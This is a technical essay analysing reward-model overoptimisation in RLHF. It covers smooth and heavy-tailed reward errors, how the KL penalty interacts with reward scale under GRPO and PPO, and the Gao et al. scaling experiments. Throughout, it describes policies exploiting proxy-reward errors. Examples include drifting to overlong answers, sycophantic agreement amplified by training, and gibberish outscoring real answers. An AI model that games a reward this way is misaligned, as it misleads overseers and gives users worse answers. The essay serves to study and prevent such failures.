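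Text is made of discrete tokens, so there is no gradient to follow from one answer to a slightly different one. Standard RLHF samples whole answers and averages over them, so its policy gradient misses errors that change sharply between similar answers. Methods that search directly for high-scoring inputs, including some that use a learned score to design objects, can exploit these errors.

Policies can also narrow as they train. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a single situation, a normally distributed policy with adjustable width settles at a strict local maximum only when its width has shrunk to zero. If language models behave similarly, gradual errors would dominate early in training and rapid ones would gain influence later. The KL penalty would then also help keep rapid errors harmless, because it discourages collapse onto one way of answering.

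Averaging can also mislead a policy. Campo and colleagues at Facebook noticed that their recommendation systems sometimes settled on low-value products between groups of high-value ones. A policy with a single broad peak cannot fit two separate groups of good products, so it may settle in the gap between them.

A reward model's errors may also tend to be smooth even before policy optimisation begins. Campo and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks learn slow variations in their target before rapid ones. A reward model trained for only one pass over its data might therefore have learned the broad trend but not the exceptions. Nobody seems to have measured this for reward models.

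### Answers that share features

Language-model answers don't lie on a line, so the idea needs some other measure of how similar two answers are. Shang and colleagues provide one by studying a policy in which each answer $y$ has a fixed list of features $\phi(y)$ and a logit, $\langle\phi(y),\theta\rangle$, which is the sum of those features weighted by the policy's parameters $\theta$. The policy turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function,

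$$\pi_\theta(y)=\frac{\exp\langle\phi(y),\theta\rangle}{\sum_z\exp\langle\phi(z),\theta\rangle},$$

so raising one answer's logit by 1 multiplies its odds by about 2.7. If training follows the exact gradient in very small steps, the logit changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\langle\phi(y),\theta_t\rangle=\pi_{\theta_t}(y)\,\hat A(y)\,\|\phi(y)\|^2+\sum_{z\neq y}\pi_{\theta_t}(z)\,\hat A(z)\,\langle\phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle,$$

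where $\hat A$ is the advantage. The first term is the answer's own contribution, its probability times its advantage, scaled by the size of its features. The sum contains the contributions of all other answers. Each raises the logit of $y$ if it has a positive advantage and similar features, and lowers it if its advantage is negative.

Even an answer that the policy never samples can therefore become more probable. Suppose the policy is equally likely to write answers of 100, 200, 300 or 400 words, and that an answer's only feature is its length, measured in hundreds of words above or below the average of 250. The features are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose also that all four answers are equally good, and that the reward model is wrong by one point on each.

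If the reward model underrates the two shorter answers and overrates the two longer ones, the average of error times feature is 1. A 2,000-word answer has a feature of 17.5, so its logit rises at a rate of 17.5, even though the policy has practically no chance of writing it. If the reward model instead overrates the 100-word and 400-word answers and underrates the two in between, the products cancel and the logit doesn't move. Errors that alternate from one length to the next cancel only partly. They leave an average of −0.5, so the logit falls at half the rate it rose in the first case. With more answers, alternating errors cancel more fully.

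How hard an error pulls the policy depends on how smooth it is in the policy's features, not the reward model's. An error that changes gradually in the reward model's features could change abruptly in the policy's, and its effects would then mostly cancel out. But developers often build a reward model from a language model like the one they are training, as with InstructGPT, so the two probably treat many of the same answers as similar.

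### Errors on improbable answers

Shang and colleagues' result that wrong scores on improbable answers hardly matter seems to contradict the importance of false optima. To state it exactly, let $Z$ be a set of answers that the reward model scores wrongly, and let every other score be correct. Let $\Delta$ be the largest error in $Z$, and $B$ the length of the longest feature vector. All rewards lie between −1 and 1. If

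$$\pi_{\theta_0}(Z)\le\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\,e^{10B^2T}},$$

then up to time $T$, training on the proxy reward and training on the true reward produce policies that differ by at most $\epsilon$ in the probability they give to any set of answers. A false optimum in an unseen region usually has a tiny starting probability, so why would it matter what score it gets?

One reply is that the guarantee weakens quickly. Take $B=1$, an error of 2 (the largest possible), and a tolerance $\epsilon$ of 0.05. At $T=1$ the guarantee covers sets of answers whose starting probability is at most about 2 in a million. At $T=2$ the limit is 1 in 10 billion. In Shang and colleagues' simulations, which used a learning rate of 0.1, one unit of time is about ten training steps, so the guarantee covers very little after twenty steps.

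This reply is weak by itself, because a guarantee that no longer holds doesn't prove that anything goes wrong. The proof assumes that the probability of improbable answers grows as fast as it could. Rewards between −1 and 1 limit every advantage to 2, so no logit changes faster than $2B^2$, and the total probability of $Z$ can grow by at most a factor of $e^{4B^2t}$. Whether real growth comes close to this bound depends on shared features.

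If the answers share no features, a rare answer's probability grows extremely slowly. An answer with a starting probability of one in a million and an advantage of 1 at first raises its own logit by only a millionth per unit of time. If all other answers tie, it needs about a million units of time, or ten million steps, to become common. If similar answers instead keep raising its relative logit by 1 per unit of time, its probability grows a million-fold in about 14 units, or 140 steps. The policy therefore moves according to the trend in scores among the answers it already produces, and a false optimum's high score does almost nothing to attract it from far away.

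The one-dimensional model gives numbers for the length example, where correct scores supply that trend up to 300 words. In this example, the true reward rises by one point per hundred words up to 300 words and then falls at the same rate, while the proxy reward keeps rising. The policy starts at an average of 100 words with a standard deviation of 50, so it writes more than 300 words about 3 times in 100,000. At first, the two rewards pull the policy almost equally. After one unit of time, the average is 200 words under the proxy reward and 199 under the true reward.

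The runs diverge near the edge of the data. Under the true reward, the first answers beyond 300 words score worse than slightly shorter ones, so the average length settles at 300. The proxy reward does not score these longer answers lower, and after five units the average is 600 words. The average true reward in the proxy run starts at 1.0, peaks at 2.6 when the average length reaches 300 words, and falls to zero by the end.

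The theorem is therefore compatible with the danger of false optima. Wrong scores for very long answers have a negligible effect while the policy rarely produces such answers, but they become decisive once correct scores have made those answers common.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues call errors on improbable answers benign, along with wrong scores that fall below the policy's initial average proxy reward. That average only rises during training, so an answer with such a score keeps a negative advantage and rarely gains probability. It therefore makes little difference whether a bad answer's score is slightly or far too low. An exception is a low score for the best answer, because training would then fail to find it.

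Some errors are even beneficial, because training on the true reward can stall at a mediocre answer. In one simulation there are five possible answers with true rewards of 1, 0.8, −1, −1 and −1. The policy starts with a probability of 0.5 on the mediocre answer, worth 0.8, and between 0.05 and 0.15 on the best one. When the best answer starts at 0.05, the average reward is zero, so its logit rises at $0.05\times1=0.05$ and the mediocre answer's at $0.5\times0.8=0.4$, eight times as fast. The policy concentrates on the mediocre answer and then stalls, because nearly every sample is the same and there is hardly any advantage left to learn from.

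If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average falls to −0.9. The best answer's logit then rises at a rate of 0.095 while all the others fall, and the policy goes directly to the best answer. The same happened with sampled gradients instead of exact ones. The incorrect scores have this effect even though they start with a lower reward variance, and higher variance otherwise tends to make learning faster.

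The accompanying theorem states that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is improbable enough, but the delay it guarantees grows slowly as that probability falls. With correct scores, the time to reach the best answer grows at least as fast as its starting probability to the power −14/13. With the low score for the mediocre answer, it grows at most as fast as the starting probability to the power −1. The ratio between these two bounds rises less than threefold when the starting probability falls by a factor of a million, although the actual delay could be longer than the bounds imply.

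Shared features can reverse the result. If the best and the mediocre answer have opposed features, making one more likely makes the other less likely, and the policy stalls for longer or never reaches the best answer. If their features are similar enough, making the mediocre answer more likely helps the policy reach the best one. Wrongly giving the mediocre answer a low score, an otherwise beneficial error, then keeps the policy from reaching the best answer.

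The most familiar harmful error is scoring a bad answer above the best one. A bad answer with a middling score can also hold up training if it starts out more probable than the best answer and scores above the average for the policy's current outputs. The policy then stalls around this false optimum for the same reason that it stalled around the mediocre answer.

Shang and colleagues tested this idea on Qwen3-1.7B, an open language model, with prompts that set two formatting rules. One reward gave half a point for each rule the answer followed, and the other gave one point only if the answer followed both. When one rule was much easier at the start, the model could end up learning only that rule with partial credit, but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. In the main example, however, the all-or-nothing reward led the model to learn both rules in roughly half the runs and neither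 in the rest. Partial credit worked well with other pairs of rules. A more gradual reward makes it easier for learning to start, but learning can also stop too early.

### What the theory leaves out

The one-dimensional model lets the policy change in only one way and keeps its shape fixed. A real policy's answers can vary widely in length but little in tone, so the same reward model might have errors that are effectively smooth in one respect and rough in another. The answers can also change in many ways at once, and a gradual error in any of them may be enough to mislead the policy.

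The results of Shang and colleagues cover many answers, but only for one prompt, with exact gradients and fixed features. Training a language model changes its features, so answers that start out unrelated can become similar. It also changes the answers to many prompts together. A preference for long answers learned on questions that need detail can spread to questions that need a single word, where the policy would otherwise rarely have written much. This spread gives smooth errors another way to make improbable answers more likely, which a one-prompt theory cannot describe.

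### Testing the theory on language models

Reward-model tests usually report ranking accuracy, which counts every wrongly ordered pair equally. If some errors are benign, a measure that ignores them should better predict how well training goes. Shang and colleagues' harm-aware accuracy counts a pair as correct if the better answer scores higher, or if the worse answer scores below the average score of the policy's answers to that prompt, which they estimated from ten samples.

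The researchers trained four small language models against each of 13 reward models, using the RLOO version of policy gradient, about 9,800 prompts and a weak KL penalty. Another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the true reward. They rescaled rewards to the same spread in every batch, so differences in score scale cannot explain the results.

From their tables, we can calculate the rank correlation between accuracy and the improvement in true reward, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Using harm-aware accuracy raises the correlation from 0.14 to 0.29 for Llama-3.2-3B and from about −0.1 to 0.4 for Llama-3.2-1B. It stays near −0.2 for OLMo-2-1B and at 0.34 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Harm-aware accuracy probably makes little difference for Qwen because an untuned model's own answers score so low that few answers in the dataset fall below their average.

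This support is modest, because with 13 reward models a correlation would need to reach about 0.56 to rule out chance at the usual 5 per cent level. The experiment also tested the claim about improbable answers by giving more weight to pairs that the policy was likely to write, but this did not consistently help. However, the weights used the average probability per token, which makes the differences between probable and improbable answers look far smaller than they are.

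The individual results are more striking than the correlations. The table lists the average change in true reward for three of the reward models.

| Language model | GRM-Llama3.2-3B (accuracy 85.0%) | internlm2-1.8B (82.8%) | RM-Gemma-2B (77.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.374 | +0.220 | +0.329 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +0.457 | −1.945 | +0.403 |
| OLMo-2-1B | +0.218 | +0.281 | +0.275 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | +2.257 | −0.969 | +2.011 |

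The internlm2 reward model ranks answers more accurately than RM-Gemma-2B, and for OLMo it was the best of all 13 reward models. But when Llama-3.2-1B was trained with internlm2, a GPT judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original ones in only 0.9 per cent of cases, compared with 73.3 per cent after training with RM-Gemma-2B. On a second set of prompts, internlm2 again lowered Llama-3.2-1B's average true reward, but the standard deviation across three runs was larger than the average drop, so results must have varied widely between runs.

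The same reward errors can ruin one policy and leave another unharmed. The theory predicts this when the outcome depends on which answers a policy can reach. But we can't tell from these figures what misled the two models. Either a gradual trend or an isolated error that happened to lie close to where those models started would fit them. To tell the two apart, one would have to save the policy's answers throughout training and check whether the proxy reward rose steadily or jumped when the policy found a particular kind of answer.

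## How a confident reward model overpowers the KL penalty

A reward model error that changes gradually across responses keeps pushing the policy in one direction, while the KL penalty pulls it back towards the reference policy. The policy settles where the two balance. Larger score gaps push harder, so the policy settles further from the reference, possibly on responses unlike any that people compared.

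### Where training comes to rest

If the policy could be any probability distribution over answers, the training objective would have a single best solution, which Liu and colleagues write as

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The divisor $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, solve the formula for the score, which gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$, and put that into the objective. For one prompt, the objective becomes

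$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The policy affects only the second term, which is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and negative otherwise.

The score and the penalty weight $\beta$ appear in the solution only as the ratio $r/\beta$, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), which credits the solution to Korbak and colleagues, notes that varying this ratio traces the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Doubling the scores therefore moves the policy further along this trade-off curve.

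Small differences in confidence have large effects here. For two answers A and B,

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\,\Big(e^{\,r(A)-r(B)}\Big)^{1/\beta}.$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, the quantity in brackets is the predicted odds that a person prefers A. With $\beta$ at 0.04, training multiplies A's probability relative to B's by those odds raised to the 25th power. If the reward model predicts that 62 per cent of people prefer A, this factor is about 200,000. Doubling the scores raises the prediction only to 73 per cent, but it raises the factor to about 40 billion.

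Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, compares the KL penalty's weight to the scale in economists' logit models, which sets how strongly choices concentrate on the best options. He proves that if the reward model's scores equal the answers' true quality, the optimal policy makes high-quality answers more likely, so average quality cannot fall.

### Doubled and flattened scores

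A one-dimensional example shows what happens when a reward model's scores are right only within the data. Each answer is a number $y$, and the policy is a normal distribution over $y$ with a fixed standard deviation of 0.5. Its mean $m$ starts at 0, the mean of the reference policy. The true reward is $y-y^2/4$, which peaks at $y=2$. People have compared only answers between 0 and 2. The reward model gives a score of $0.8y$, and the KL penalty has coefficient $\beta=0.1$.

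The KL divergence from the reference is $m^2/(2\times0.5^2)=2m^2$. Training therefore maximises

$$0.8m-0.1\times2m^2=0.8m-0.2m^2,$$

which is highest at $m=2$. The expected true reward is $m-m^2/4-0.06$, where the last term comes from the scatter of answers around the mean. It rises from −0.06 to 0.94.

Doubling the scores to $1.6y$ keeps every pair of answers between 0 and 2 in the right order, so ranking accuracy on the data stays perfect. But the objective is now $1.6m-0.2m^2$, which is highest at $m=4$, where the true reward is back at −0.06. The reference policy would give an answer of 4 or more only about 6 times in $10^{16}$. The penalty for moving there is still substantial, at 3.2 points, but the proxy reward rises by 6.4.

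A third reward model scores an answer $y$ at $1.6y$ up to $y=2$ and at 3.2 beyond that. Raising the mean $m$ now increases the expected score at a rate of 1.6 times the probability that an answer is below 2. At $m=2$ that probability is one half, so the rate is 0.8. The penalty grows at a rate of $0.4m$, which is also 0.8 there, so training again ends at $m=2$.

| Reward model | Final mean | KL divergence | Expected true reward |
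|---|---|---|---|
| $0.8y$ | 2 | 8 | 0.94 |
| $1.6y$ | 4 | 32 | −0.06 |
| $1.6y$, flat beyond 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.94 |

The doubled and flattened reward models give identical scores between 0 and 2, so no test on the comparisons could distinguish them. Both are overconfident in that range. If people's choices follow the true reward, 73 per cent prefer an answer of 2 to an answer of 0, but both models predict 96 per cent. This overconfidence does no harm in the flattened model, so the harm in the doubled model comes from its confidence outside the range of the data.

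A developer who noticed the problem could raise $\beta$ to 0.2, which brings the policy's mean under the doubled reward model back to 2. Stopping early would also work, since the mean passes 2 on its way to 4. Gao and colleagues found that their KL penalty acted much like early stopping. But developers normally use one $\beta$ for all prompts. If the reward model gave doubled scores on only half of them, a $\beta$ of 0.1 would let the mean reach 4 on those prompts, while a $\beta$ of 0.2 would hold it at 1 on the other half, giving a true reward of only 0.69 there.

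### When the scale cancels

Some training methods remove the overall scale of the scores before it can compete with the penalty. GRPO, in the standard form that *MiniOpt* (2026) sets out, computes the advantage of answer $i$ in its group of samples as

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

with $r_i$ for the answer's own score, $\mu$ for the average score in its group and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of those scores. The KL penalty is a separate term, which this division does not touch. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8. Doubling the scores makes no difference to training, because only the shape of the reward survives.

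Scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 also give the same advantages, so the division enlarges tiny gaps. With only two answers in a group, it keeps only the sign of the difference, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. A reward model that scores two answers almost equally then has as much influence as one that scores them far apart.

*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) works out the effect for answers that are simply right or wrong. With raw rewards, the optimum's distance from the starting policy depends on how often that policy is already right. Standardising the rewards makes the distance depend, to a first approximation, only on $\beta$. A question that the policy gets right 1 per cent of the time then moves it as far as one it gets right half the time, whereas with raw rewards it would move it about 25 times less.

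The same penalty weight can therefore have different effects in different methods. *Plan-R1* (2025), which applies GRPO to trajectory planning, notes that scores between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every advantage. If developers tune $\beta$ with this division in place and then remove the division without retuning, the penalty dominates and holds back improvement. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares the original GRPO with Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division. The scale of the scores matters again in Dr. GRPO.

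Normalisation does not make a false trend safe. In the illustration, GRPO with large groups and $\beta$ still at 0.1 takes both $0.8y$ and $1.6y$ to a mean of 5, where the true reward is −1.31. The scores have spreads of 0.4 and 0.8 respectively, so dividing by the spread gives a push of 2 in both cases, which balances the KL penalty's pull of $0.4m$ at $m = 5$. Raising $\beta$ to 0.25 would bring both means back to 2. The flattened reward model ends at a mean of about 2.6, with a true reward of 0.84, instead of the 2 it reached with raw scores. Flattening still helps a great deal, but less than with raw scores, because the spread shrinks as most answers in a group reach the top score, and dividing by it enlarges the remaining advantage of answers above 2 over the few below it.

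PPO often includes the KL penalty in the reward, so the reward for each answer is $r(x,y)-\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. Doubling the reward model's scores doubles only the first term. Dividing the combined reward by its spread then scales both terms equally, so the first term keeps its doubled weight relative to the penalty. A doubled reward model therefore overpowers the penalty under this kind of PPO but not under standard GRPO. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that, for right-or-wrong rewards, moving the penalty into GRPO's reward before the division changes the objective itself.

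The scale of the reward also cancels out when developers adjust $\beta$ during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. In the illustration, both linear reward models end at 2 with a target of 8, and at 4 with a target of 32.

PPO's clipping changes none of these end points, because it limits only how fast the policy moves.

### Rare answers with very high scores

So far the whole distribution has moved together. The exponential in the optimum can also favour a small group of answers with exceptional scores, even if similar answers score badly on average. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the change in how often any behaviour occurs. If $g(y)$ is 1 for answers that show the behaviour and 0 for the rest, the change is

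$$\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g(y),\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big).$$

When the KL penalty is strong, the exponential is close to a straight line, so the direction of the policy's change depends on average scores. As the penalty weakens, the highest scores come to matter most.

Suppose half of the reference policy's answers correct a user's mistake and half agree with it. Corrections all score 1.5. Of the agreeing answers, 99 per cent score 0 and 1 per cent score 4.5, so they average 0.045. With $\beta=1$, training reduces the share of agreeing answers from 50 to 30 per cent. If all scores double, the reward model still ranks every pair of answers the same way, but training raises the share of agreeing answers from 50 to 80 per cent.

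### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine the extreme case, in which very high scores are rare but not rare enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential, so that

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\,P(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every }t>0.$$

"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily small.

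The proof raises the total probability of answers scoring above a high threshold $t$ to $c/t$. Each of those answers scores more than $t$, so the average rises by roughly $c$ or more, however high the threshold is. The KL cost is about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(X>t)}.$$

If the tail falls exponentially, the logarithm grows in proportion to $t$, so each extra point of reward requires the same increase in KL divergence. For a normal distribution, the required increase rises with $t$, and for a heavy-tailed one it falls towards zero. For example, with $P(X>t)=1/t^3$ and $c=10$, the policy gains 15 points at a KL divergence of 0.15 when the threshold is 1,000, but only 0.0003 when the threshold is a million. With a heavy tail, $Z(x)$ in the closed-form optimum is infinite for every $\beta$, so no best policy exists.

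Whether people get better answers depends on the true reward. If the true reward is light-tailed under the reference policy, a tiny KL divergence can barely change its average. The policy then has a huge proxy reward but is no better than the model it started from, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. This part of the argument holds however the errors relate to true quality, but catastrophic Goodhart cannot happen if the proxy reward is bounded.

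Their opposite result does need such an assumption. If the true reward $V$ and the error $X$ are independent and both light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true reward without limit. The weight in the optimum splits into $e^{V/\beta}e^{X/\beta}$, so with independence, training favours good answers just as it would without error.

The illustration with doubled scores shows why independence matters. A score of $1.6y$ is normally distributed under the reference policy, so its tail is light, yet training ends with no gain in true reward. Error and quality are dependent here, because the error grows steadily with $y$ while quality falls once $y$ exceeds 2. Kwa and colleagues offer dependence as an explanation for the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues observed, since the reward models Kwa's group tested appeared light-tailed. They also show that the guarantee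 can fail even when errors average zero at every level of quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), which drops the independence assumption, likewise finds that the outcome depends on how errors relate to quality as well as on the weight of the tails.

Smooth errors can therefore overpower the KL penalty without heavy tails. Heavy-tailed errors on isolated answers pose a different danger. The penalty permits policies that exploit them, but policy gradient may never sample those answers. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that whether a real run reaches one depends on the training dynamics.

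### Tails in real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores on 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, as did the Pythia model's scores on 30,000 random strings of tokens. The distribution of Starling's scores on random strings was ambiguous.

Sampling rarely produces extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and its log probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that gave this answer 1 per cent of the time would gain only about 0.02 points at a KL divergence of 13.35, which is very little for such a large divergence. These models are small and date from 2023 or earlier, and the researchers note that a stronger search might have found worse cases.

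A later search on a newer reward model found the gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers by 26 points. If that text is as improbable per token as Starling's was, at about 10 units of log probability, then with $\beta=0.04$ the penalty subtracts 0.4 points per token and cancels a 26-point lead after about 65 tokens. The penalty could still exclude longer gibberish but might not exclude shorter strings.

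One reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online post by Kwa and colleagues, objected that an answer with a reward high enough to change the policy should be easy to spot in training as an outlier. Kwa and colleagues accepted the criticism and now describe detecting such a policy from its behaviour as "difficult" rather than "impossible". They remained concerned about future training methods whose rewards people cannot inspect. Another reader asked what happens if true reward is heavy-tailed as well as the error. Kwa and colleagues replied that the KL penalty then permits almost any combination of quality and error, so the theory makes no prediction without further assumptions.

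Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, deliberately made a reward model's tails heavier. They raised each score's absolute value to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign, which leaves the ranking of every pair unchanged. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the altered scores with GRPO for up to 1,500 steps and measured true reward with a stronger reward model. Under a KL penalty, true reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point, while proxy reward generally kept rising. Under penalties based on Rényi divergence, which weight large increases in an answer's probability more heavily, true reward rose and levelled off.

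This is direct evidence that changing the spacing of scores can ruin training even when their order stays the same. It does not show that ordinary reward models have heavy tails, and the researchers say that open ones usually look light-tailed on familiar prompts. The size of the scores may not explain the collapse. If the researchers' GRPO divides by the spread within each group, as the standard form does, no advantage in a group of eight can exceed 2.65, however extreme the score. But the division does not restore the original spacing. Scores of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 normally give the second-best answer an advantage of +0.45. Raising the scores to the eighth power changes that advantage to −0.42, and only the top-scoring answer gains probability.

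## Experiments on the size, accuracy and spread of reward models

In the best measurements of the effect of size, larger reward models are usually safer to optimise a policy against, although one might expect reward models to become more dangerous as they grow larger and more confident.

### Larger reward models and the overoptimisation curve

Gao and colleagues made these measurements in 2022 with language models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold reward as better. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using PPO without a KL penalty, and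 recorded the gold reward as the policy changed.

They expressed how far a policy had moved as $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. The gold reward followed the curve

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $R$ is the gain over the starting policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the results. The slope of the curve is $\alpha-\beta-\beta\log d$, which reaches zero at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The gain there is $\beta d^*$, and any further training makes the answers worse. By the time the policy has moved 2.7 times as far, the whole gain is gone.

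One value of $\alpha$ fitted reward models of every size, but $\beta$ fell steadily as the models grew, roughly with the logarithm of their parameter count. Even a small fall matters, because $\beta$ appears in an exponent. With $\alpha=1$, for example, the gold reward peaks at a gain of 1.36 and a KL divergence of 7.4 when $\beta=0.5$, but at a gain of 1.79 and a divergence of 20 when $\beta=0.4$. A larger reward model therefore allows more training before the answers get worse, and the policy at the peak is better.

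The fall in gold reward also says something about the errors behind it. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward $V$ plus an independent error $X$, and both are normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers with a proxy reward of $s$, the average true reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid V+X=s]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}\,s.$$

If the two variances are equal, half of every increase in proxy reward is real and half is noise. True reward rises more slowly than proxy reward but never falls. It did fall in the experiments, so independent normal noise cannot be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the range of the training data, where the patterns the reward model learned no longer hold.

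If they are right, larger reward models had smaller errors in unseen regions, which is strong evidence against the idea that capacity itself makes a reward model misleading. But this conclusion depends on how they interpret $\beta$. The researchers recorded rewards and did not examine how gradually any reward model's scores change between similar answers. Their phrase "smooth coefficient scaling" means that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ change steadily with size.

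The experiment also provides little evidence about confidence. The labels recorded only which answer had the higher gold reward, even when the two rewards were nearly equal, so the proxies' score gaps did not match real probabilities. Gao and colleagues corrected the scale of the scores in their later analysis. Without a KL penalty, the scale probably made little difference to training.

Another limitation is that the proxies and the gold model were all GPT-3 models. The researchers warn that different reward models may make correlated errors, in which case a proxy would look more reliable when judged by the gold model than when judged by people. A proxy with 3 billion parameters may also imitate a 6-billion-parameter model more easily than it could people.

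### Best-of-n sampling

Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws $n$ answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Here the gold reward followed $R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$. They chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

Best-of-n doesn't average over answers as policy gradient does, so a single overrated answer can be selected as soon as the policy produces it. One question in the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the smallest set that contained the right answer, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold reward was 0.48. With 100 samples, the top answer was about tornadoes, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. With 30,000, it was about potholes, and the gold reward rose to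 0.55. The clean curve appears only when results are averaged over many questions.

At first, PPO needed a larger rise in proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher. One would expect this if best-of-n also exploits isolated errors that PPO averages out. The two methods differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### More data, larger policies and the KL penalty

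Training on more comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation in tests with a 12-million-parameter reward model. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Repeating the same data did not help. Averaged over sizes, the held-out loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, against 0.693 for guessing. One pass through 8,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave a substantially better gold reward.

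Gao and colleagues suspected that reward models with the same held-out loss would be equally robust, whether they reached it with more parameters or more data, but they found only weak evidence for this. If it is true, larger reward models are more robust only because they predict preferences better.

A larger policy did not exploit the reward model faster. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion, since its answers were already better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. With only two policy sizes, the experiment can't rule out a trend among much larger models.

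At any given KL divergence, policies trained with the KL penalty had a higher proxy reward but no more gold reward, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. It did no more for gold reward than early stopping would have. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend heavily on their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that fit a policy directly to comparisons, without a separate reward model. Performance again rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, and smaller models extrapolated more strongly on length. A small model may rely on length because it cannot represent subtler differences between answers. If reward models behave the same way, more capacity would make them less likely to extend a simple trend too far. However, in these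 methods the policy also serves as the reward model, so the result does not isolate the effect of the reward model's size.

### How much a given number of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, every answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma_V$. A policy may move by a KL divergence of at most $K$, and it learns about the rewards only from $M$ comparisons. They prove that its average gain in true reward is at most

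$$\sigma_V\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The first limit holds because a KL divergence of $K$ lets a policy choose roughly the best of $e^K$ answers, and the best of $n$ normal draws lies about $\sigma_V\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average. The second holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one brings no expected gain.

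With 300,000 comparisons and $p=0.001$, the second limit takes over at a KL divergence of 6.4, where the gain is at most 3.6 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons would raise this maximum gain to only 4.2 standard deviations. The result holds however well the reward model fits the data, so greater capacity cannot raise the limit.

But the model leaves out the cause of smooth errors, because it assumes that each answer's reward is independent of the others. A comparison between two answers therefore contains no information about a third, so the best reward model gives every unseen answer the average score and cannot extend a trend past the data. In the model, too much optimisation against that reward model stops helping but does no harm. A real reward model that extends a false trend can do worse than the formula suggests.

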